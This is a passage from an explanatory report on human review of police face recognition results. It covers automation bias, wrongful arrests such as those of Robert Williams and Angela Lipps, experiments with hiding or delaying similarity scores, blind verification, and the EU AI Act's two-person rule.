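The last column assumes that the force logs every rejected alert as false, because nobody stops the person to check. The independent reviewer's 363 mistaken rejections would then make the system look almost 30 times worse than it is, whereas the reviewer who confirms everything would keep the recorded rate low. The rate can therefore be low even when reviewers depend completely on the system, and in a log like this, their dependence would help keep it low.

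Real operators who judged independently would probably reject fewer true alerts than this, since a pair that passes a strict threshold may be easy to recognise as the same person. But a force might still prefer an operator who confirms every alert, because the independent reviewer in the table spares about 10 people a mistaken stop and lets 363 wanted people go. A force that makes that choice should not present the operator's review as the main protection for the other 13, who depend instead on the officer who approaches them being willing to believe their documents.

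The Home Office has a better layout for its records of live face recognition at ports. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) lists incorrect alerts and incorrect interventions in separate columns, so the difference between them would show how many false alerts the reviewers stopped. At Holyhead from 10 to 12 November, the system scanned 2,038 faces and raised no alerts, so the reviewers had none to judge.

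Even these two columns would not show which true alerts a reviewer had wrongly rejected. A force could estimate how many there were by having other examiners judge the stored images afterwards, with rejected and accepted alerts mixed together and the first reviewer's answers hidden. It would have to do this before deleting the images, which happened within 30 days in the London trials.

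## Audits and wrongful arrests after searches of stored images

Detectives who search stored photographs have days or weeks to check a candidate, while the operator of a live system has seconds. But detectives can't ask the candidate for identification on the spot, so a mistake that an officer in the street might correct in minutes can last until a lawyer finds an alibi. These searches show how human review works when time is not the main problem. They apply only partly to live alerts, because a detective searching stored images usually has many candidates to choose from.

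### What the British inspectors found

British police ran 291,341 face recognition searches of stored images in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026). Biometric Update put the total for 2024 at about 250,000. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, says forces compare a suspect's image with a national database of more than 16.5 million facial records. A trained operator reviews the most similar images and passes any apparent match to the investigating officer, who is supposed to check it again and weigh it against the other evidence. The officer therefore knows that the software returned the image and that the operator saw an apparent match.

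In December 2025 the APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, said the database's software was in some circumstances more likely to wrongly match black and Asian people than white people. Police leaders were confident that training and established procedures protected the public from this bias. In effect, they were relying on human reviewers to catch the extra errors. The government asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to investigate.

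In November 2026, the police inspectorate reported that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). RFR is retrospective facial recognition, the police term for searching stored images. Intelligence gives a detective someone to investigate, whereas evidence can help to justify an arrest. Inspectors also found that some investigators made too few other enquiries before acting on a possible match, and that in a few cases officers relied too heavily on the results and acted inappropriately.

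These failures happen after the operator's review, but they affect how useful that review is. An operator can reasonably forward a doubtful candidate if they expect the detective to look for other evidence, but the detective has no reason to look if they think the operator has already established who the person is. Each then leaves the decision to the other, so nobody decides whether the match is correct.

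Some users had uploaded blurred images or images with several faces. People in Barragan's experiment relied more on the system when masks hid part of the face, so a blurred image may make the software less reliable and the reviewer more dependent on it. CaraComp reports that forces also did not always log their searches, so a person could become a suspect without any record of why.

Inspectors wrote of "some investigators" and "a small number of cases", which establishes that the failures happen but not how often. A force with incomplete logs could not calculate the rate.

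### New York searches that no supervisor reviewed

In 2025, the Intelligence Division of the New York Police Department (NYPD) ran about a third of its roughly 26,000 face recognition analyses without a supervisor's review, according to an audit described in CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026). The city's inspector general for the police published the audit, with 17 recommendations, on 17 November 2026. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* reports that the department largely complied with the city's law on surveillance technology but had gaps in training, oversight and record keeping.

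A supervisor's signature on every search might not have added much. A supervisor who sees the analyst's chosen candidate before looking at the faces is in the same position as Curley's participants, who read a super-recogniser's opinion first and shifted their answers towards it. Comparing the reviewed searches with the unreviewed third could in principle show what supervisors contribute. If the leads they approved were wrong less often than the others, that would suggest the review was working. But someone would have to know how the leads turned out, and whether analysts had sent supervisors only the difficult ones.

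Investigators also searched with public photographs of well-known people in place of a suspect's image, which the department's policy forbids. Suppose the only picture of a shoplifter is too blurred to search, so a detective uses a photograph of an actor the shoplifter resembles. The search returns people who look like the actor, and the similarity scores measure their resemblance to someone unconnected to the case. A reviewer could still compare each candidate with the picture of the shoplifter, but the blur would make that comparison difficult too.

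The NYPD's policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), describes searches of a gallery of arrest and parole photographs. Searching beyond that gallery requires a senior officer's approval in the specific case. The Legal Aid Society (2025), the city's largest group of public defenders, told the inspector general that it knew of cases in which the police had not kept to this limit. A larger gallery may contain the right person when the usual one does not, but it also contains more strangers who look like that person, and reviewers find those candidates the hardest to reject.

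### From a search result to an arrest

The department's policy calls a match "solely an investigative lead and not probable cause for arrest". Probable cause is the degree of suspicion that American police need to arrest someone. Forces that follow such a rule need evidence besides the match, and in several wrongful arrests they relied on another person's opinion of the same resemblance.

Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit in January 2020 was the first of these cases to become widely known. In October 2018 a man had stolen five watches from a shop. An analyst at the Michigan State Police used a still from the shop's video to search the state's photographs. *The New York Times* reported in 2020 that her system would have displayed a row of candidates from each of two algorithms, with confidence scores. Williams's old driving licence photograph was reportedly only ninth on the list, so she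 did not simply accept the top candidate. The record does not show whether the scores influenced her choice.

Her report warned the Detroit police, in capital letters, that it was not a positive identification. A detective then showed Williams's photograph and five others to an employee of the shop's security contractor, who picked him out. The employee had not been in the shop during the theft and had only watched the video. Her choice was therefore a second comparison, made from memory, with the same images the software had used, though it looked like an eyewitness identification.

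Police held Williams for about 30 hours. When detectives showed him the still, he held it up beside his face to show that he was not the man in it. Anyone who handled the case could have made that comparison with a recent photograph during the months before the arrest. Detroit later agreed, in a legal settlement, to restrict line-ups that follow a face recognition search.

New York police arrested another man, Trevis Williams, in April 2025 over an incident of public lewdness in Manhattan. In this case the victim, who had seen the offender in person, picked Williams from a set of photographs after a face recognition search had suggested him, according to *The New York Times*. *The Chief* reports that the suspect was 5 feet 6 inches tall and Williams is 6 feet 2. Detectives need separate evidence such as height, which the software never measured. Police held Williams for two days, and his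 lawyer says prosecutors continued the case even after the defence gave them evidence that he had been nowhere near the scene.

In the case of Angela Lipps, a detective checked the match without a witness. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a false identity card to withdraw money from banks, and face recognition software returned Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, as a possible match. According to news reports on the court documents, the detective looked at her driving licence photograph and social media pages and wrote that her facial features, body type and hair appeared to match the suspect's.

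The detective already knew that the software had suggested her. The similarity of her facial features added little evidence, because the software had selected her because of those features. Her hair and body type were partly new information, but many women would have matched them. Bank records later showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the crime. By then she had spent 108 days in jail in Tennessee, a figure CaraComp also gives. She was in custody for nearly six months in total.

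In January 2026, Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. *The Guardian* reported that a search of the national database had matched him to the burglar. Choudhury said that the man in the footage looked about ten years younger than he did. The force replied that the investigating officers had based the arrest on their own visual assessment after the face recognition match.

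The phrase "own visual assessment" in that reply establishes little about the officers' independence. They may well have looked carefully and decided for themselves, but they knew the software had selected the man for his resemblance to the burglar. In the terms used earlier, they lacked procedural independence and had little chance of statistical independence. A single decision cannot show whether they had causal independence.

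A match can also make police discount evidence that should overturn it. When police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, arrested a man named Dillon for allegedly trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's, he told them he had been more than 300 miles away. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports that the match was the key evidence they used against this alibi. Local reports put the match score at 93%. Anyone who mistook that score for a 93% chance that Dillon was the culprit would have thought he was very likely lying.

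Police later cleared Dillon, and he joined a lawsuit against the department in June 2026. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, attributes wrongful arrests in Jacksonville to the same mistake, in which police treated candidates from a search as probable cause instead of investigating them separately.

### Why a line-up adds less than it seems to

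Detectives often turn to a witness after a search because an eyewitness seems to have information that the software lacks. The victim in Manhattan did, since she had seen the man in person, not just on video. But her choice of Trevis Williams was still weaker evidence than an ordinary identification, because he was in the line-up as a result of the face recognition search.

In an ordinary line-up, the police suspect someone for a reason unrelated to his face, such as a fingerprint or a tip. They mix his photograph with those of several people known to be innocent, called fillers. If the suspect is also innocent, there is no particular reason for him to look more like the culprit than the fillers do. A witness who guesses will usually pick a filler, and the police will know the choice is wrong.

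A witness is more likely to mistake an innocent suspect for the culprit if the police found him through a face recognition search than through a tip, because the search selects people for the resemblance that misleads witnesses. Suppose that one stranger in a million looks enough like a burglar to fool someone who saw him. An innocent man named in a tip has a one in a million chance of being such a lookalike. But a database with photographs of 16.5 million different people would contain about 16 of them, and the software is designed to find them. The real database has several records for some people, so the number would be lower.

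To illustrate how much this can matter, suppose that a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time and that half of the suspects police put in line-ups are guilty.

| How an innocent suspect came to be in the line-up | Chance that the witness picks him | Likelihood ratio of a pick | Share of picked suspects who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police had a reason unrelated to his face | 6% | 10 | 91% |
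| Software found him as a lookalike | 30% | 2 | 67% |
| He looks exactly like the culprit | 60% | 1 | 50% |

In the first row, the witness picks someone 36% of the time when the culprit is absent, and the choices are spread evenly over six photographs. In the second, the suspect gets far more than a sixth of the choices because he looks more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up does. A detective who treats the second kind of line-up like the first would believe that about one in eleven of the suspects picked is innocent, when the true figure is one in three. This is another form of double counting, because the same resemblance produced both the lead and the identification.

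Police can make the line-up fairer by having it run by an officer who does not know which photograph shows the suspect. That officer cannot give the witness hints, even unintentionally, but the witness can still prefer the best lookalike without a hint. Detectives could instead use other candidates from the same search as fillers, so that everyone in the line-up resembled the culprit. An innocent suspect would then stand out less, but the witness would also find it harder to pick out a guilty one. If the witness chose a filler, police would no longer know that the choice was wrong, because one of the other candidates might be the culprit.

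Witness identification is weakest when the witness has seen only the video, as in Detroit. An eyewitness may remember a man's voice, his walk or his height compared with her own. Someone who only watched the recording cannot add any of this, so their identification is no more useful than a detective's colleague comparing the photograph with the still.

Evidence that does not depend on appearance would be much more useful. For example, an innocent lookalike is no more likely than any other innocent person to have a phone record placing them near the shop. Lipps's bank records and Dillon's distance from the scene were evidence of this kind, and both counted against the match. A check on a candidate's whereabouts is also the least likely to repeat a reviewer's mistake about the candidate's face.

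### How many cases are known

Published counts of wrongful arrests linked to face recognition are small, and they cover different things. In June 2026, CBS News reported over a dozen such arrests in recent years. In November 2026, CaraComp reported that the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, had counted at least seven confirmed misidentifications, six of them of Black people. According to The Chief in December 2026, Legal Aid says it alone has seen seven wrongful arrests involving the technology in New York over five years.

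The three figures cannot be added, because some cases probably appear in more than one of them. Legal Aid's figure suggests that the national counts are too low, because it comes from one organisation in one city yet equals the Innocence Project's total and exceeds the count of half a dozen. Public defenders in most places may be less able than Legal Aid to find out whether the police used face recognition.

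The known cases are also an unusual selection. Lipps and Dillon had been hundreds of miles from the scene, and Trevis Williams was eight inches too tall. An innocent person of the right height who was home alone nearby would have had much more trouble proving the match wrong. Some such people may have pleaded guilty or been convicted. Others may never have learned that a face recognition search first led police to them, particularly where the police kept no record of it.

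In Britain, the APCC said in December 2025 that there was no evidence of harm from the database's bias in any individual case, and added that this was "more by luck than design". Thames Valley Police arrested Choudhury the following month. His arrest shows that the lack of known cases offered little reassurance, though it does not prove that the bias caused the error, because software that was equally accurate for everyone would still sometimes pick the wrong man.

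Dividing the known cases by the number of searches would give a tiny but meaningless rate. The 26,000 searches in New York came from one police division in one year, while Legal Aid's seven cases came from its own clients over five years. Most searches also do not lead to an arrest. In Britain, about 216,000 searches returned a possible match in the year to March 2026. If one in a thousand of those had led to a wrongful arrest, there would have been more than 200 that year, and it is not clear that anyone would have counted them.

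These cases also can't show how often reviewers succeed, because every wrongful arrest after a search is by definition one in which the checks failed. When an analyst correctly rejects a lookalike, no arrest or lawsuit follows, and the man never learns that he was a candidate. Newspapers would carry the same stories whether reviewers caught 99 of every 100 lookalikes or only half of them.

To measure the success rate, an auditor would need a random sample of all searches, including those where the reviewer rejected every candidate, and would have to find out later who was in each probe image. The auditor would also need to know what the reviewer saw on the screen and in what order. Police rarely keep such data. FutureScot reports that in March 2025 a review of Scottish police searches recommended collecting better data on how effective the searches are and analysing what training staff need.

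## Tests of procedures that hide or delay the score

To tell whether a reviewer judged the faces independently, an auditor has to know what the reviewer saw and in what order. The software can control this by withholding the similarity score or by showing it only after the reviewer has answered. A supervisor can also send the same pair of faces to a second person who doesn't know the first one's answer, or include pairs that the police force knows are mismatches.

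Forensic scientists developed most of these procedures for fingerprints and other traces. The table shows how far published research has tested them.

| Procedure | Tests on faces | Tests on other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the score | Yes, with volunteers | Partly, on fingerprint lists |
| Hide case details | No direct test | Yes, in small fingerprint studies |
| Shuffle the candidate list | None | Fingerprints, with unclear results |
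| Judge first, then see the system's answer | Yes, with volunteers | Yes, in other kinds of judgement |
| Blind verification | Only of its premise, that an earlier opinion influences the next person | In use for fingerprints, but without a measured effect |
| Plant known mismatches among real alerts | None | None as a safeguard |

### Hiding the score and the case details

Hiding the score on a single alert is simple. The screen leaves out the number but still shows the two faces and anything that helps to compare them, such as the age of the watchlist photograph. The reviewer can still tell from the alert that the score passed the threshold, but not by how much.

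Hiding the score should have little effect on reviewers' accuracy, because adding a score to a verdict made little or no difference in the experiments by Carragher and Hancock and by Kokje and colleagues. Mueller and colleagues found a benefit when scores replaced verdicts, but a score can't replace the verdict on an alert, because the alert is itself a verdict.

A system can also hide the score until the reviewer asks for it. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* with 77 people who judged 160 pairs of faces. Participants always saw the verdict of a system that was right 92.5% of the time. For half the pairs, they also saw a similarity percentage, and for the other half they could press a key to see it.

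They pressed the key for 12% of the pairs with a correct verdict and 20% of those with a wrong one, so they had some sense of which verdicts to doubt. After asking for the percentage, they followed the verdict less often than when the percentage appeared from the start. This made them less accurate when the verdict was correct. They were somewhat more accurate when it was wrong, but not significantly. Overall accuracy was about the same in both halves of the test.

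This arrangement is close to an alert with a hidden score, because people knew the verdict throughout. But they chose when to look, and probably looked when they already disagreed with it. The experiment therefore cannot show that the delay itself made them more sceptical.

Hiding information is safer than telling people to disregard it. Fysh and Bindemann's students could not fully ignore labels. *Bias is persistent* (2025) cites an analysis of 48 tests with 8,474 participants, in which inadmissible evidence also influenced jurors' verdicts despite instructions to ignore it.

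The Dutch police hide case details from most of their fingerprint examiners, according to *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023). One examiner who knows the case assesses the mark from the crime scene and decides how much effort it deserves. The examiners who compare the prints see little more than a case number, an identifier for the mark and the name of the unit that entered it. They cannot look up the candidate's name, and they do not handle cases from their own region.

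A live team could divide its work in a similar way. The operator would compare the faces without seeing the offence, which would appear only on the device of the officer approaching the person. This would not slow the comparison, but the officer would need to see any warning about weapons before setting off.

Gibb and Riemen do not report whether the Dutch arrangement reduced errors, and nobody has directly tested it on face alerts. Stewart and Kukucka's experiment with biographies had no group that saw only the faces.

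### Shuffling a candidate list

Removing the scores from a search of stored photographs does not hide the system's ranking, because reviewers can still see it in the order of the candidates. This problem does not arise with an alert, which has only one candidate.

Gibb and Riemen worry that if an accurate system puts 95% of the matches examiners find at the top of the list, examiners may pay less attention to the other candidates or skip them. The Dutch police are therefore considering removing the score and shuffling the list. Stewart and Kukucka say examiners have advocated this, citing Gibb and Riemen, who say only that the force is considering it and that it needs more research.

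Shuffling the candidates could make reviews much slower. Suppose a list has 20 candidates, and the right one is ranked first 95% of the time and is otherwise equally likely to be in any other position. A reviewer who starts at the top and stops at the match will look at 1.5 candidates on average, or 10.5 if the list is shuffled. Shuffling would not slow a reviewer who is told to compare every candidate anyway.

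Dror and Wertheim's experiment with shuffled fingerprint lists could not separate the effect of the order from the effect of the scores, and there is no comparable test with faces. A useful face test would ask reviewers to record their choice from a shuffled list, then show them the system's ranking and let them look again at any high-ranked candidate they had rejected.

### Judging first and seeing the score afterwards

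Linear sequential unmasking began as a remedy for circular reasoning in fingerprint work. An examiner who looks back and forth between a smudged mark and a suspect's clear print may see features in the mark that are only in the print. Such reasoning contributed to the FBI's wrong identification of Brandon Mayfield in the Madrid bombing case. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach partly in response to that finding.

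Under the procedure, the examiner studies the mark alone and writes down its features before seeing the suspect's print. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the examiner may revise these notes afterwards, within limits, but must document any change.

Dror and Kukucka expanded the procedure in 2021 to cover other kinds of evidence and information. Examiners using the expanded version start with the evidence itself. The remaining information should follow in order, with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant first, according to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*. *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), from CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, summarises a tool that helps laboratories plan this order.

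For a face alert, the reviewer would first look at the camera image alone and note what is visible. The reviewer would then see the watchlist photograph and record whether the faces match. The score would appear only after that. It is relevant and fairly objective, but it is likely to bias the comparison. The reason the person is on the watchlist would come last, because it has no bearing on whether the faces match.

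Psychologists have tested the central step, in which a person answers before seeing the system's verdict. In *The Effects of Making Independent Judgements and Time Pressure on Human Use* (2023), an honours thesis at the University of Adelaide, 74 people judged 80 pairs of faces. For each pair, they answered, saw the verdict of a system that was right 95% of the time, and answered again. The thesis compared them with 74 people from Carragher, Sturman and Hancock's experiment, who had seen the verdicts with the faces.

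Contrary to the thesis's prediction, people who had already committed to an answer did not overrule wrong verdicts more often. When the verdict was wrong, 64.5% of their final answers were right, compared with 68.2% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, because each person saw only four wrong verdicts in one group and two in the other. The groups also came from separate studies. Overall accuracy was similar in both groups.

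Kokje and colleagues tested a variation with 86 people, who each judged three blocks of 40 pairs of faces. In one block they had no help, and in another they saw the system's verdict alongside the faces. In the third they answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted their answer, in which case they could change it.

The next table shows how often people in the two studies were right about pairs that the system got wrong. Some of the figures are calculated from the published ones.

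| | Adelaide thesis | Kokje and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, before seeing the verdict | 78% | 74% |
| Final answer, after a chance to change it | 65% | 62% |
| Answer when the verdict appeared with the faces | 68% | 72% |

In both studies, people's first answers were better than their final ones. After seeing a wrong verdict, they abandoned 18% of their correct first answers in the thesis and 16% in Kokje's experiment. Kokje's participants also gave significantly worse final answers on pairs with a wrong verdict when they judged first than when they saw the verdict from the start.

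Kokje and colleagues still conclude that judging first can reduce overreliance, because participants accepted fewer of the wrong verdicts they saw. But this count leaves out the quarter of cases in which a participant's first answer matched the wrong verdict, so the software showed no verdict and nothing prompted a second look. These cases matter because a person wrongly flagged is no better off when the reviewer makes the system's mistake independently than when the reviewer copies it.

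Being sure of the first answer gave only limited protection against a wrong verdict. In a second experiment in the thesis, 56 students rated their confidence. When they had answered "definitely" and the verdict was wrong, 43% of their answers moved towards the verdict, though some may only have dropped to "probably".

Kokje's variation would be particularly risky for live alerts. An alert could conflict with the operator's decision only if the operator rejected the match, so an operator who confirmed a match would never be prompted to reconsider.

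Out of 100 alerts, 90 of them true, the careful reviewer from the earlier examples confirms 76.5 true ones and 2 false ones. In Kokje's experiment, people changed their answer 59% of the time when a correct verdict contradicted it and 16% of the time when a wrong verdict did. If the reviewer changed rejections at the same rates, the confirmations would rise to about 84.5 true alerts and 3.3 false ones. The reviewer would catch about 8 more wanted people, but the likelihood ratio of a confirmation would fall from 4.25 to about 2.9.

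Kokje and colleagues also let 80 people choose whether to see the system's verdict. Participants asked for it on 27% of pairs and then tended to follow it. When they did not ask, they avoided some of the system's mistakes but made more of their own, so overall accuracy did not change significantly. A detective searching stored photographs could work this way, but the operator of a live system cannot, because there is nothing to review until the system has given its verdict.

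Research on other tasks gives little reason to expect more from changing the order of information alone. In *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations*, people using an AI system's advice to spot deepfakes did equally well whether they received the advice with the material or after making a first judgement. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, participants classified deaths from a single gunshot wound. They changed their autopsy-based conclusions to fit the circumstances of the death, regardless of which they learned first. However, an autopsy reveals relatively little about such cases, so the circumstances may have deserved more weight than a similarity score does.

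Oberlader and Verschuere tested sequencing in assessments of criminal risk and reported in *Bias is persistent* that it did not protect people from the influence of irrelevant information. Kukucka and Quigley-McBride, who both worked on the tool that CSAFE summarises, published a defence of sequencing, and *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025) replied to it. None of these tasks involves comparing two faces, but the findings are a reason not to assume that a first judgement will hold after someone sees more information.

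### A record of one alert

Having reviewers judge before they see the score is still useful if the police force keeps their first answer, because that is the only answer the score could not have influenced. The form below, with invented entries, would preserve it.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| First judgement, from the faces alone | Different people, fairly sure (14:02:06) |
| Score revealed | 0.66, with a threshold of 0.64 (14:02:08) |
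| Final judgement | Same person, unsure (14:02:13) |
| Reason for change | The beard hides the jaw, and the ears look alike |

The software should lock the first answer before it displays the score, or a busy reviewer may fill in both answers at the end. It should also show the score after every first answer, including confirmations, so that a low score can raise doubts about a confirmed match.

Reviewers who change their judgment after seeing the score should point to what changed their mind in the images, if anything there did. Those who deferred to the score should be free to say so, so that a detective knows their confirmation adds no evidence to the alert.

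With such records, a force could count how often reviewers change "different" to "same" after seeing the score, which it cannot do from ordinary logs. Anyone weighing the evidence later should combine the score with the first judgement, because the final judgement may already reflect the score, and combining the two could count it twice.

The force also has to decide which answer officers act on. It could let reviewers change "same" to "different" freely but require a second person's agreement for the opposite change. In the example above, ignoring all changes from "different" to "same" would prevent 1.3 false confirmations but miss 8 more wanted people. Having a second person check those changes could recover some of the 8. Researchers have not tested such a form or rule on face alerts.

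### Habits from earlier alerts

If reviewers record a first judgement before seeing an alert's score, that score can't influence the judgement, but what they have learned from earlier alerts still can. In the study by Mueller and colleagues, volunteers' first answers drifted towards "match", even though they always answered before seeing the system's answer to that pair. The deepfake study also found that people's trust in the system changed as they used it.

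In London, where nearly all the recorded alerts are true, an operator has good reason to expect a match before looking at either face. Hiding the score would not change that expectation, and the police cannot hide the alert itself from the operator.

### Planting known mismatches

A force could measure how strong these habits are by adding test alerts to the real ones. Each test alert would pair a stored camera image with a photograph of a similar-looking person known to be someone else, so the force could count every confirmation as a mistake.

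If an operator confirmed 8 of 40 test alerts, the operator's estimated confirmation rate would be 20%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The Metropolitan Police had 2,435 alerts in eight months. If the force had added enough test alerts to make up one in 20 of the total, it would have collected about 128 answers. That would be enough to estimate the rate for all its operators together to within about 7 points, but too few to judge each operator separately.

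The tests would also change the behaviour they measure, because false alerts would no longer be so rare. At London's ratio of true to false alerts, Anna, the invented reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.7, would do best by accepting about 99% of the false ones. If one alert in 20 were false, her best criterion would be

c = ln(1/19) / 1.7 ≈ −1.7

and she would accept about 81% of them. Among the 13 false alerts in the London record, this would spare about two people a mistaken stop. She would also reject about 12 of the 2,422 true alerts, nearly all of which she would otherwise have accepted. To make her more cautious than this, the force would have to plant more tests or tell her that it considers a false confirmation worse than a missed match.

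Test alerts would be awkward in live use. An operator who looks for the person in the street won't find them and will soon realise that the alert is a test. The software would also have to keep the test off street officers' devices and cancel it as soon as the operator answered, in case a real alert arrived. Test alerts would be easier to use in searches of stored photographs, because the reviewer never expects to see the person face to face.

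Nobody has published a trial of planted mismatches in face recognition work. Dror and colleagues slipped prepared lists into fingerprint examiners' casework, which shows that something similar is possible, although they did it for research. Gibb and Riemen suggest a separate "Error Proof Lab", where examiners would work on very similar prints from different people and then study how their mistakes happened. That could teach reviewers a lot about lookalikes, but people who know they are being tested may be more careful than they are at work.

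*Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes an evidence line-up, in which the examiner has to pick the right reference sample from several, including some known mismatches. For an alert, the reviewer might see the watchlisted person among a few lookalikes. Choosing a lookalike would reveal a mistake, but choosing the watchlisted person would be weaker evidence of a correct match, because the system selected that face for its resemblance to the passer-by. Comparing the extra faces would also take time.

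### A second reviewer who does not know the first answer

In many fingerprint departments, one examiner hands a conclusion to another, often more senior, for checking. Gibb and Riemen describe how the first examiner can pass on opinions and pressure along with the case, for example by calling it an easy identification or mentioning a promise to give the investigator a result before lunch.

The Dutch police use blind verification to prevent this. When an examiner reports an apparent match, two others analyse the mark, and the software stops each from opening the other's work. They see the candidate's print only after finishing this analysis. If they disagree, three more examiners can compare the prints separately and then discuss them as equals. If those three cannot agree, the most cautious opinion stands. Up to eight people work on one mark, though the police often skip the last stage because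 other prints have already identified the same person.

Even these examiners are not completely blind. They receive the mark only after a colleague has reported a match, so they can guess what that colleague thought. A force could prevent this by also sending them some rejected pairs. Second reviewers of face alerts would need the same mixture of reported matches and rejected pairs.

Curley and colleagues found that an earlier opinion can sway people, which is a reason to hide it. Kramer (2025), in *Fusing ChatGPT and human decisions in unfamiliar face matching*, also notes that pooling two people's separate answers improves accuracy. But no published experiment has measured whether blind verification catches more false face alerts than an ordinary second check.

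In a live control room, two operators could review the same alert at the same time on separate screens. The software would hide their answers until both had responded, so the check would take only as long as the slower operator needed. The force would need twice as many reviewers, and would miss more wanted people if both had to agree. The European Union's requirement that two people separately confirm certain matches adds much less protection if the second person knows what the first decided.

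The force would also need a rule for disagreements. At Romford, the officers in the van agreed to intervene whenever their opinions differed. Under the Dutch rule, they would have let the person pass.

### What hiding the score costs in accuracy

Reviewers probably make more mistakes if they never see the system's answer, because a good system usually judges faces more accurately than the person checking it. In Kokje's experiment, people were significantly less accurate when they had no help than when they saw the system's verdict at some point.

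In that experiment, final accuracy did not differ significantly between people who judged the faces before seeing the system's verdict and people who saw both together. Those who judged first gave the right final answer 93.2% of the time, slightly more often than the system at 92.5%. The Adelaide thesis also found that delaying the verdict did not reduce overall accuracy. A force can therefore get a first answer that the system hasn't influenced without making final answers less accurate on average, although wrong verdicts will still make some final answers wrong.

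People who judge well alone also seem to use the system better. In Mueller and colleagues' verdict group, people who were more accurate without help tended to achieve a larger share of their possible improvement once they saw the verdict (a correlation of 0.37). Their general trust in AI was unrelated to how much they improved.

A live alert already tells the reviewer that the score passed the threshold, so the score itself adds only how far above the threshold it was. A computer could combine that margin with the reviewer's first judgement, as Phillips and colleagues did with photographs. The weight given to each would need testing on real alerts, because too much weight on the score would turn the reviewer's rejections into confirmations.

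### What fits into a few seconds

The full sequence is too slow for a live alert, because the person may leave before the operator has studied the camera image alone, compared it with the watchlist photograph, read the score, reconsidered and written down a reason.

Reviewers probably have time to give a quick first answer before they see the score. The students in the Adelaide thesis saw each pair of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and were right 84.5% of the time before they saw the verdict. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the durations, but the students did worse on mismatches when they had less time, and false alerts are always mismatches. They were also comparing photographs in a quiet test rather than watching a crowd.

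During a live deployment, the operator could press "same" or "different" before the score appeared, and officers could act on that answer. The software would record the score and the time, and the operator could add reasons afterwards. Officers in the street would have to wait for the answer before moving, and in the London trials they did not always wait.

A detective with a still from a shop's camera has time to judge the match before seeing the scores. Recording that judgement would take a few minutes, and a colleague could make a blind comparison the next day.

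## What laws and standards require of the reviewer

Police forces could adopt most of these procedures without a change in the law, but no rule described below requires them to. Laws and official guidance usually require a person to check the system's result, and many require that person to be trained. The European Union will require two people to check it, though governments can exempt the police. None of the rules requires a force to hide the similarity score from the reviewer.

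### The European Union's two-person rule

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes some AI systems as high-risk, including those that identify people at a distance by their faces. Its rules on human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, require suppliers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly and overrule it. The systems must also enable these people "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias.

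A supplier could probably meet the duty about automation bias with a warning in the training material or on the screen. In the experiments, warnings seemed at most to weaken a system's influence, so a reviewer who is fully aware of automation bias can still be influenced by it.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes live cameras that search a crowd for people on a watchlist. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Either person can therefore prevent a stop by disagreeing. At Romford, by contrast, officers with handheld devices could order a stop that the control room had rejected. The rule does not apply to systems that only check whether travellers are who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

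The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This exemption isn't automatic, so police in a country that passes no such law must still follow the rule. If most governments use the exemption, the strictest rule on human review will mainly protect people flagged by private companies and other public bodies, rather than people the police might arrest.

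No one has to follow Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July delayed it, as the law firm Cooley reports in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It will now apply to systems of this kind from 2 December 2027, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

Since February 2025, another part of the Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding abducted people or suspects in certain serious crimes. Even then, police may not base a decision that harms someone legally on the system's output alone. The rule does not specify how a reviewer should examine the faces.

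### Separate but not blind

Two people can verify a match separately even if the second knows what the first decided. Suppose an operator confirms an alert, marks it "confirmed" and passes it to a colleague, who compares the faces alone and confirms it too. A court might well accept that they verified the match separately. But the colleague knew the operator's answer before looking, like the participants in Curley's experiment who first read a super-recogniser's opinion.

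The Act's introductory notes, called recitals, do little to close this gap. Recital 73, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to operate the system. It also says that users of the system should not face an "unnecessary burden". It does not mention hiding the first person's answer or the system's score.

The invented careful reviewer can show how much the wording matters. This reviewer confirms 85% of true alerts and 20% of false ones. Suppose a second, equally good reviewer sees the first one's answer and follows it 60% of the time, and that their mistakes are otherwise unrelated. Out of 100 alerts, 90 of them true, the results would be:

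| Arrangement | True alerts confirmed, of 90 | False alerts confirmed, of 10 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 76.5 | 2 | 4.25 |
| Two reviewers, the second knows the first answer | 71.9 | 1.4 | 5.9 |
| Two reviewers, neither knows the other's answer | 65.0 | 0.4 | 18.1 |

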